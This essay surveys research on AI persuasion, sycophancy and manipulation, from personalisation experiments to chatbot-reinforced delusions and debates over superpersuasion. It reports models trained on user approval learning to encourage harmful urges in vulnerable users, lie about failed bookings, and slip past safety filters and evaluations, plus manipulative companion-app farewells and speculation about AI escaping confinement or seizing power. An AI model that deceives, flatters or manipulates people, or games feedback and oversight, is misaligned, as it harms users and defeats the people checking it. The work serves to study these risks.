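In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people it had not trained on, Centaur gave the choice they made a typical probability of about 64%. The specialised psychological models for each experiment gave about 57%, as did the language model Centaur was built from. The improvement is small, and critics have questioned what explains it. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found that Centaur still predicted choices well when they removed the task instructions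 from some of the experiments. This suggests that it had partly learned patterns in the order of people's answers, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

Other researchers simulate specific people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as each person would. It matched their answers 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the simulation was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. A simulation given only basic facts such as age, sex, race and politics was 71% as accurate, so the interviews added 14 points.

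A larger test in 2025 had less impressive results. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the people across 19 new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simulations given only demographic facts. A high score like this can be misleading because, if most people choose 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a program that always guesses 4 will seldom be far off, even with no information about them. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2, though it improved with more personal detail. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones.

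Even if a simulation correctly predicts that you oppose a new airport, that prediction doesn't show whether you would respond better to an argument about jobs or one about cheaper holidays.

### Does tailoring work?

Personalisation means tailoring a message to what is known about its recipient. The most cited evidence that it makes AI more persuasive comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had 900 people take part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation.

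Dalmiere and colleagues report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than its human rival 64.4% of the time, and that it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. Both figures express the same result, because raising even odds by 81.2% gives a 64.4% chance. The result compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had anyway and doesn't measure what personalisation adds. GPT-4 without the data had no clear lead over humans, but the data may still have made very little difference.

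*Levers* compared the same models with and without personal data, on a far larger scale. One version gave the model the listener's starting opinion and written reasons for it. Others trained models on conversations that included nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI, or gave these facts to the reward model. The average gain in persuasion was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point.

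Most other results fall between these. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 did about as well as professional political campaigners and gained little on average from matching its message to the reader. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person consistently raised less than both generic and correctly personalised ones. The literature was still thin in late 2025, when *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalisation.

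One likely reason the studies disagree is that they measured different things. People often rate a tailored message as more persuasive, but that doesn't mean it persuaded them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied chatbots' personalities and emotional styles in conversations about charity. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but it didn't consistently change how much they gave.

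Another reason is that a chatbot already learns about its listener during the conversation. If someone says a flight tax would stop her visiting her mother in Spain, the chatbot learns more from that than from her age and education. In Salvi's debates, each side made its opening statement before hearing from the other, so knowing facts about the opponent in advance may have helped more. Small studies are also more likely to be published when their estimates happen to be high, and the plausible range for Salvi's 81% ran from about 26% to 161%.

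The arithmetic of tailoring is also unforgiving. Suppose there are two arguments for a policy, and each moves half the population by 12 points and the other half by 8. Anyone who uses the same argument on everybody gets 10 points on average. Someone who always knew which argument suited which person would get 12. If the guess is right 60% of the time, the average is

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4

This gain of 0.4 points happens to be close to the one in the *Levers* study. Someone who always guessed wrong would get 8, which fits the failure of wrongly personalised charity appeals. So the small measured gain could mean that people differ little in which arguments persuade them, or that today's models guess badly. More data will never help much in the first case, but it might in the second.

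The experiments can't settle which it is, because they used only a few facts or a paragraph of text about each person. Trevor's argument concerns years of recorded behaviour, which a platform has and academics don't. The digital twin results suggest that having hundreds of a person's answers instead of a few facts improves prediction only somewhat, and prediction is the easier half of the task. But this evidence is indirect, and a test of tailoring with a platform's full records would be much better.

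### Which cause does most of the work?

Personal data, which is central to Trevor's theory, made the least difference. Models became more persuasive mainly through post-training and through instructions to pack in information. The UK AI Security Institute draws a similar conclusion in its summary of the *Levers* results and ranks post-training above scale. That ranking is clearly right for small open models, where adding a reward model increased persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computation did. It is less clear for leading models, where the reward model added only 0.6 points. The evidence for those models is mostly the gap between two versions of GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI can say what produced it.

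A model can learn to persuade from observation alone. Llama 3.1 8B shifted people's opinions by about 6 points after being trained to predict text and then trained on ordinary chat, with no practice at persuasion. Larger models trained on more text were more persuasive, but the gains came slowly, with no sign that these models suddenly discover something new about people.

Feedback from real attempts to persuade added something that observation had not, but as far as anyone can tell, it was mostly more facts per minute, a tactic debaters have long understood. Trevor would have predicted stranger discoveries, but the reward model had little chance to make any, because it learned from about 56,000 conversations and could choose only among replies that the persuading model would have written anyway. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more conversations and train a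 model's replies directly on their results. It's still unknown whether that would produce anything more powerful than a longer list of facts.

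## Do chatbots manipulate people without being told to?

Companies already train chatbots partly on users' reactions. They mostly record whether people liked a reply, because a thumbs-up button collects that easily, and seldom record whether it changed anyone's mind. Training for approval can still teach a model to influence people, even if nobody at the company intends it, because flattering someone or hiding bad news often pleases them as much as helping them does.

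### How approval teaches influence

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. At first, 20% of the model's replies to such messages endorse the plan and 80% raise doubts. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the endorsements and 50% of the doubts, and the company trains the model to write more replies like the ones people approved. Out of 100 replies, 14 endorsements and 40 doubts win approval, so endorsements rise from 20% to 26%. Each further round multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4:

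odds after n rounds = 0.25 × 1.4ⁿ

About half of the replies endorse the plan after four rounds, and 88% do after ten. The calculation does not include whether the restaurant is a good investment.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In real training, people usually compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the chatbot trains to score well with the reward model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2023 a team led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic found that the people comparing replies sometimes preferred a sycophantic one to a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy was observational and did not separate the effect of a biased reward from that of the training algorithm. As *Via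 Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the paper's mechanism, if replies that endorse the user's view already tend to score higher, the reward model learns to score agreement as part of a good reply, and training makes agreement more common.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also claims that no amount of such data can solve the problem, because a choice between two replies can't show whether the preferred one was better or only more agreeable. That seems too strong, since a rater who knew the restaurant trade would mark down a false reassurance, and companies can also reward accuracy. But an ordinary user asking for advice often can't tell when a reassurance is false.

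A chatbot trained on approval is rewarded directly for its effect on the reader, whereas a pure predictor might steer people only because that makes them easier to predict.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on user feedback could push a model toward manipulation. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which also supplied their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely and the disapproved kinds less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long.

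| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| A user asks for a flight, and the booking software fails without the user seeing it | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea |
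| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. This is surprising because the method relied on the model producing a slightly more harmful reply by chance and being rewarded for it.

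Not every user in the therapy situation would realistically reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues varied the users. They gave each simulated user a short background that suggested either a gullible person who depended on the chatbot or an independent one, and only the gullible users rewarded harmful replies. When just 2% of users were gullible, the model still learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the background did not describe them as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

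Suppose 98 of every 100 users reward sober advice and two reward encouragement. A model that encourages everyone displeases 98 users, and one that encourages no one displeases two. Only a model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. That often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked in every situation. In the therapy and political situations, the model learned to give harmful replies from borderline examples the filter let through. In the flight situation, the filter stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk people out of travelling,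 which is harder to notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. A company that relied on those tests could have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem.

The researchers also let the model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes while explicitly planning to deceive them. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced its answer, so this may not be evidence of intent, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

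The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real people, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama. But conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour worse, apparently because the training became unstable.

Some evidence comes from real people. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval for answering questions about long texts and for writing code. The models got better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but their answers were not correct more often. This effect is much milder than encouraging drug use, but it occurred even though the people had been asked to catch mistakes.

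### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, which then had about 500 million users a week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw the problem by 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

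OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account lists several changes made at once, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

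Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test was bound to be unreliable, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well when users are judging it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

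This is the best evidence that the mechanism operates outside simulations, but it is OpenAI's own account, which the company called an early assessment. OpenAI reported no test that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown. It also reported nothing like the selective targeting of susceptible users seen in the simulations.

### What agreeable replies do to people

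*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes preregistered experiments in which 1,604 people received advice about a personal conflict from either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who got sycophantic advice became more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

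The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. So a chatbot can mislead without saying anything false. If a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and the chatbot only restates her side in better words, she learns nothing that would make her call her sister. The experiments measured what people intended to do, but did not track whether they reconciled.

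Sycophancy matters in technical work too. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a sycophantic chatbot and with a less sycophantic one. Most could not tell the two apart, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. One participant marked a chatbot down as unreliable for pointing out a fault that the participant didn't believe was there. The researchers treat this as relying on the chatbot too little, and it is also a small example of an honest reply losing approval.

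*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which sycophantic chatbots raised people's confidence, and studies the effect with a task in which people try to discover a hidden rule. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and you guess "even numbers going up by two". If an assistant offers 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24 as further examples, both follow the rule, but they also fit your guess, so you become more certain of a wrong answer. The example 3, 7, 50 would have shown you that your guess was wrong. An assistant can therefore make people overconfident without saying anything false, just by choosing examples that fit what they already believe, and careful reasoning doesn't protect someone who assumes the examples are a fair sample.

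### Manipulative tactics with and without instructions

In nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for a policy. In about half of the conversations, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the rest, they instead told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A language model then searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and pressure to conform.

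At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other people or groups were the most common. So a model may resort to pressure when it is given only a goal, but this is weak evidence about chatbots that have nothing to promote, such as one helping someone plan a holiday.

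More manipulation seldom produced more influence. On public policy, people changed their beliefs and actions about equally whether or not the model had been told to manipulate them. The instructions increased its influence in a few cases, such as strengthening people's existing preferences about investments. On health, the model without the instructions was worse than the information cards at strengthening beliefs. Within the conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind, while attacks on others and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with larger ones. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt mainly when a listener is already resisting.

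Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people. That is a reason to be cautious about the exact rates from any simulation, including those Williams and colleagues reported.

Companies that sell chatbots as companions have a clearer motive to manipulate, since they profit when users stay. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 farewells from popular companion apps and found that roughly four in ten got a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In controlled chats, these replies got people to stay and send more messages. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies told the chatbots to do this or the models learned it in training.

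### Conversations that deepened delusions

The most serious harm so far has come from long conversations in which users developed or deepened delusions, false beliefs held firmly against all evidence. Journalists call this "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis, as *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes. That review describes a typical course in which a person starts by using a chatbot for practical tasks and moves on to personal questions. The chatbot agrees with an unusual idea, the person develops it further, the chatbot agrees again, and the person gradually loses touch with reality.

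Most accounts come from the press. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who later recognised that they had been deluded. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues analysed 20 media reports for a 2026 review in *Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Mint's *The dangers of sycophantic AI*, they found chatbots especially prone to encouraging delusions of grandeur. Some chatbots used mystical language, and some claimed to be channelling cosmic beings.

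Doctors have begun to publish cases with excerpts from the conversations. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had apparently confirmed his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Because a drug had brought on the episode, the case is evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not that it can start one.

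### How many people show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of ChatGPT users who showed certain signs of such problems in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
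|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. Small errors can also change them a lot. If the detection software wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 healthy users for psychosis, 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

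These figures also don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Roughly four people in a thousand have a psychotic disorder in any given year, so there would be many ill people among 800 million users even if chatbots affected no one's mind. But the estimates do show that a chatbot that reinforces delusions would have hundreds of thousands of opportunities to do so every week.

OpenAI also reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental illness. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on which replies were undesirable, which suggests that even experts have no settled view of the right answer.

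### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the full conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers suggest that these topics may keep people talking, or that people who talk for a very long time may eventually turn to them. They also suspect that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer.

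Everyone in the study had reported harm, so it can't show how often such conversations turn out well. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models on similar material. It cuts transcripts from 18 users into 677 conversation histories, has each model continue them, and checks the results for 16 behaviours associated with delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed such behaviours. The test is demanding because the model must break with a long conversation in which the chatbot has already played along. A model that fails might still be unlikely to start such a conversation.

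Anthropic's study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used the company's own models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, meaning that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, replaces their values or leads them to act against those values. They could usually detect only the potential for this, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion, because the transcripts seldom show what the user did next.

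About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values on the chatbot's guidance. Some people sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it immediately. One said "it wasn't me". The problems were concentrated in personal matters, with at least moderate potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

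Most often the user suggested a false belief, such as that his neighbours were spying on him, the chatbot emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. The chatbot rarely made up the belief itself. In most of these conversations the distortion grew as the conversation went on, and users seldom checked the idea against anything else.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at users' ratings of Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. Conversations that ended in regretted actions got one less often than average. People who believe something false have no reason to complain about it, so giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o affair, may catch regretted messages but miss delusions.

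Training doesn't have to follow such ratings. The team tested one of Anthropic's reward models, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 invented requests that invited a disempowering answer. Picking the reply it scored highest, out of as many as 32, made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. Unlike users, this reward model did not favour such replies, but it did not discourage them either.

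In older rating data, the share of conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models changed, the users changed or people became more willing to confide in a chatbot. They studied only their own company's product and looked at each conversation separately. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

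### Cause or pre-existing illness?

Psychiatrists mostly accept that chatbots can make delusions worse. They disagree, or are unsure, about whether a chatbot can bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Morrin and colleagues consider this unclear. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, Morrin prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" because the reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany psychosis. Many researchers think chatbots are unlikely to cause delusions in people with no prior vulnerability, and some think the press has exaggerated the idea.

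They have good reasons to be cautious. Psychosis often begins gradually, and someone in its early stages may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and become absorbed in a private theory. Such a person might spend all night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use could be a symptom rather than a cause. The same confounding problem distorts estimates of the effects of adverts. People have also long had delusions about the technology of their day, and earlier patients believed that radio or television was sending them messages.

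Unlike a television, a chatbot can answer each doubt a person raises with a new detail, at any hour, so it could plausibly turn a passing suspicion into a fixed belief. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and tendency to invent facts. On that view, the illness and the chatbot can both be responsible.

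*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of hospital records at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot were having their first episode. Chatbots may have tipped vulnerable people into illness, or people in a first episode may be younger and use chatbots more. Kwame McKenzie, a psychiatrist in Toronto, thinks that people in the early stages may be most at risk, and adds that many people with early signs never develop psychosis. If so, chatbots could do the most harm to people whom nobody had thought of as ill and who might have recovered by themselves.

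A convincing study would compare people's chatbot use before they became ill with that of similar people who stayed well. The companies have the chats and hospitals have the diagnoses, and nobody appears to have published a study that combines them.

### Is this anything like hypnosis?

Like the most dramatic responses to hypnosis, effects this strong occur in a small minority of people and depend heavily on the person, including what they expect. Someone who believes that a chatbot is a spirit or a superior mind will give its words more weight than any hypnotic induction could. In the Anthropic data, some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. That looks like the popular image of a hypnotist and a subject, but the users had set up the relationship themselves, and some were playing a role.

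The reported spirals differ from hypnosis more than they resemble it. A hypnotist needs a few minutes, and the effect usually ends with the session, whereas the spirals take days or months of long conversations. A spiral can also be worse than hypnosis, because a hypnotised person has agreed to take part and can generally stop, while someone with a delusion doesn't think there is anything to stop.

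Most importantly, a hypnotist chooses the suggestion, while in the reported spirals neither the company nor the chatbot seems to have chosen what the user came to believe. The same model that told one person he was a prophet would have told another that his boss was spying on him. Without an influencer who chose the belief, these cases don't count as mind control, however much damage they do. The older psychiatric idea of *folie à deux* fits better. In that condition, two people who live closely together, often cut off from others, come to share one person's delusion.

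The flight-booking experiment is a partial exception, because the model steered users towards a particular outcome, giving up the trip. It did so only to keep them from finding out about the error, and where they went was irrelevant. Sycophancy gets most of its strength from going along with what users already think, so it would lose most of that strength if someone used it to spread a belief of their own. It would work best on people who already half believed it.

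## How far could AI persuasion go?

No one has published results from a powerful AI system built to control people, so the effects measured so far may be well below the limit. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much more persuasive AI could become. Some expect advanced AI to become far more persuasive than any human who has ever lived. Others think the gains will stop soon after AI matches a good human persuader. A third group thinks the limit matters little, because a system only slightly more persuasive than people could still gain enormous power.

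People disagree partly because they define superpersuasion differently. Some who believe in it include bribery, blackmail and drugs. By that definition the limit is almost certainly high, since people already do extreme things under threat. It is harder to say how far an AI system could get with words, images and sound alone, whether honest or not.

### Combining the best human persuaders

A few salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can get some listeners to agree to almost anything. Each of them fails with some people, but perhaps most people are susceptible to at least one such persuader. If so, an AI system that had learned every great persuader's methods, and could tell which method suited each listener, would persuade more people than any of them. It would also never get tired, lose its temper or forget what the listener had told it.

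This argument assumes that different persuaders win over different people. Suppose ten cult leaders can each convert one person in ten. If each appeals to a different tenth, a system that could imitate all ten would convert everybody. If they all appeal to the same lonely and suggestible tenth, the system would convert no more people than any one of them.

The evidence leans towards overlap. A person's response to hypnosis depends mostly on the person and very little on the hypnotist, and in the largest study, personal data made AI systems less than a point more persuasive. In the 2026 contest against experts, Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade only by supplying information, and the systems still clearly beat the humans in 45 of 49 groups of listeners. But these were short conversations about policy, and a cult leader works on people for months.

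The same experiments show how little human persuaders differ from one another. Within each group of persuaders, ability typically varied by only about 0.7 points (one standard deviation). The elite debaters averaged 8.3 points, so if ability follows a bell curve, the best debater in a thousand would reach

8.3 + 3.1 × 0.7 ≈ 10.5 points

and the best in a billion about 12.5. The AI systems averaged 13.9. Nobody should trust a bell curve that far from its middle, but the narrow spread suggests that there are few brilliant individual techniques for a machine to collect, at least for brief typed arguments. The AI systems got beyond the human range anyway, apparently by supplying more information than a person can type.

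Believers also think it would be an odd coincidence if the best human persuader so far had reached the limit of what is possible. An ancient Athenian might not have guessed that air can get hundreds of degrees colder than it did in an Athenian winter.

Sceptics argue that people may already be near the limit of persuasive ability. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argued that our ancestors' success in having children depended on persuading one another, but hardly ever on mathematics. Evolution should therefore have left machines much more room to improve on us in mathematics than in persuasion. The reader admitted that AI's good results on r/ChangeMyView cast doubt on this argument.

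Evolution could only improve persuaders within the limits of the human body, though, and no human can write 294 words in under a second. At human speed and length, the AI systems only tied with champion debaters, as the evolutionary argument would predict. Their advantage came from exceeding human speed and length.

### Charisma and circumstance

People who think AI could become extremely persuasive often mention Hitler, who joined a party with a few dozen members and became dictator of Germany within 14 years. Sceptics reply that famous leaders succeeded because they suited their time and place, and that they seldom repeat their success in a different setting.

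The German election results support the sceptics. Hitler was already a well-known orator in May 1928, when his party won 2.6% of the vote. In July 1932, with roughly six million Germans out of work, it won 37%. In a 2018 study, the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert compared places near his rallies with similar places farther away and found that his speeches had almost no effect on the Nazi vote, except in the presidential run-off of 1932, when the campaign was unusually short and one-sided.

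*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that Lenin failed for years before the First World War gave him an opportunity, and that an AI system could also wait for one, or help to destabilise a country. It could also back many ambitious people at once and drop the ones who got nowhere. The essay adds that dictators' success can't all have been luck, because they were unusually deliberate about seeking power, and Hitler and Lenin wrote down their plans years in advance.

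That last point has the same weakness as the charity's donation log. Even if nearly all dictators were ambitious, nearly all ambitious people fail to become dictators. Someone choosing whom to back needs to know how likely an ambitious person is to succeed, but biographies of dictators show only how common ambition is among those who did. Backing many candidates would help, but how much depends on their chance of success, which is unknown.

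### Caplan's ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could write ten words that would make him kill himself. The idea is that intelligence can't make up for having almost nothing to work with, just as a superhuman chess program missing half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player.

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten words, so the persuader has plenty of possible messages. The difficulty is knowing which of them would work on Caplan, if any would, without trying them out on him. That would take a very detailed model of his mind, and the persuader can learn about him only from what he types, says or shows.

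Believers reasonably object that ten words is an unfair test. Some people talk to chatbots for hours a day, and software can already produce voices and video and respond to facial expressions. Caplan's example is strong evidence against the top level of the five-level scale, complete control of anyone by a short message, but weak evidence about what a trusted AI companion could do in a year.

Believers also distrust anyone who claims that a system has no way in. In 2023 Ben Nassi and colleagues pointed an iPhone camera at the power light of some loudspeakers that shared a USB hub with a charging phone. They recovered the phone's secret encryption key from tiny changes in the light's brightness, a channel few people would have thought of.

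However, Nassi's team knew how the encryption worked and could repeat their measurements for as long as they liked. A person can't be copied for testing, and a failed attempt at persuasion may put them on guard. AI systems are much more vulnerable in this respect, because an attacker who steals a copy can test millions of messages on it in private. If anyone discovers irresistible messages, they may well be ones that work on AI systems.

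The best-known evidence that words alone can be enough is the "AI-box experiment", a game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and someone who had said they would never release it played the guard. They could communicate only by typing. Yudkowsky has said that he won three of five games, but he has never published the conversations, so nobody can tell what persuaded the guards. The guards also knew that they were talking to a man and that releasing him would do no harm, just as Orne and Evans's volunteers assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. Real prisoners have strong reasons to persuade their guards to release them, but they very rarely succeed.

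### What trial and error could find

One argument that AI could become more persuasive is that software can learn from every conversation as it happens, whereas earlier propagandists waited months for unclear signs of success. On this view, many persuasive strategies work well only after someone has tuned them with a great deal of data. Sceptics reply that good data on persuasion are hard to get, because nobody can easily measure whether a reply changed a person's mind.

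A rough calculation shows where each side is right. To tell two tactics apart reliably, a researcher needs about

16 × (s ÷ d)²

listeners for each tactic, where s is how much listeners' changes of opinion vary and d is the difference between the tactics. Suppose s is 20 points. Detecting a 1-point difference then takes about 6,400 listeners per tactic. At £12 an hour for a 14-minute conversation, both groups together would cost about £36,000, and a million conversations would cost £2.8 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, so the cost of practice is a weak objection where short conversations are concerned.

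Small improvements in persuasion take many listeners to detect, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. But if some ordinary change in wording triggered a flaw in the mind with a 10-point effect, about 130 listeners would be enough to reveal it. Advertisers have run thousands of much larger trials, and the typical effects are tiny. That is fairly good evidence against flaws that have large effects and are easy to find by chance.

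It is weaker evidence about flaws that only a precise sequence of steps would trigger. With 20 possible tactics and six turns, there are 64 million sequences, too many to test one at a time. Reinforcement learning can search them by building on partial successes, but only if the early steps already have some effect.

The cost objection is much stronger for slow influence. Paying one person to talk to a system for an hour a week would cost £624 over a year and give researchers one result. No ethics board would let them practise turning volunteers against their families. A company with regular users wouldn't have to pay for the conversations, but it would still have to find out what the users came to believe. The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most transcripts from its persuasion experiments, partly because transcripts marked with how much each listener's views changed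 could help someone train a persuasive model.

Ginis, a Brussels professor of mathematics, physics and AI, and Klein, a co-founder of the organisation Public AI, argued in 2026 that AI may not need specific training to exploit people. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, although the company had not specifically trained it for that. They think models that improve at reasoning in general will also get better at exploiting people. The measurements so far give this only modest support, because each tenfold increase in training computation has added less than 2 points to persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test Mythos.

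Ginis and Klein also acknowledge limits to the comparison between minds and software. An engineer can say when someone has misused software because it has an intended function, but a mind has no such specification to separate exploitation from fair persuasion. Software owners also notice damage and pay for repairs, whereas a person whose beliefs have shifted usually finds reasons for the new ones.

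### Rehearsing on a simulated listener

A system could do much of its practice on a simulation instead of on real people. It might try a thousand opening messages on a model of its target, follow each through several replies, and use the best one, much as a chess program looks ahead.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tested how well several models could persuade Llama 3.1 8B, a small model playing the listener. In a single round, their average gains on the researchers' measure of persuasion ranged from almost zero to 0.23. Over three rounds, the strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, gained 1.27. The better models evidently made good use of the listener's replies.

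Real people reacted differently to repeated attempts in the paid quiz that compared Claude with human persuaders, where Claude's lead shrank with each question. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a simulated listener may not become suspicious the way a person does.

Errors also build up when a system plans ahead. Suppose the simulation's prediction of a listener's next reply is accurate enough for planning 80% of the time. A plan that depends on six successive replies would hold in only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of conversations. A chess program doesn't have this problem because it knows the rules exactly. The system could make a new plan after each real reply, so rehearsal would still help, but mostly with the next step or two.

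### Evolved resistance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think, because listeners evolved to check what they hear. Speakers would have exploited anyone who believed everything, so those who checked would have done better. Mercier concludes that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against people's existing views or interests. The tiny effects of election campaigns fit this conclusion well.

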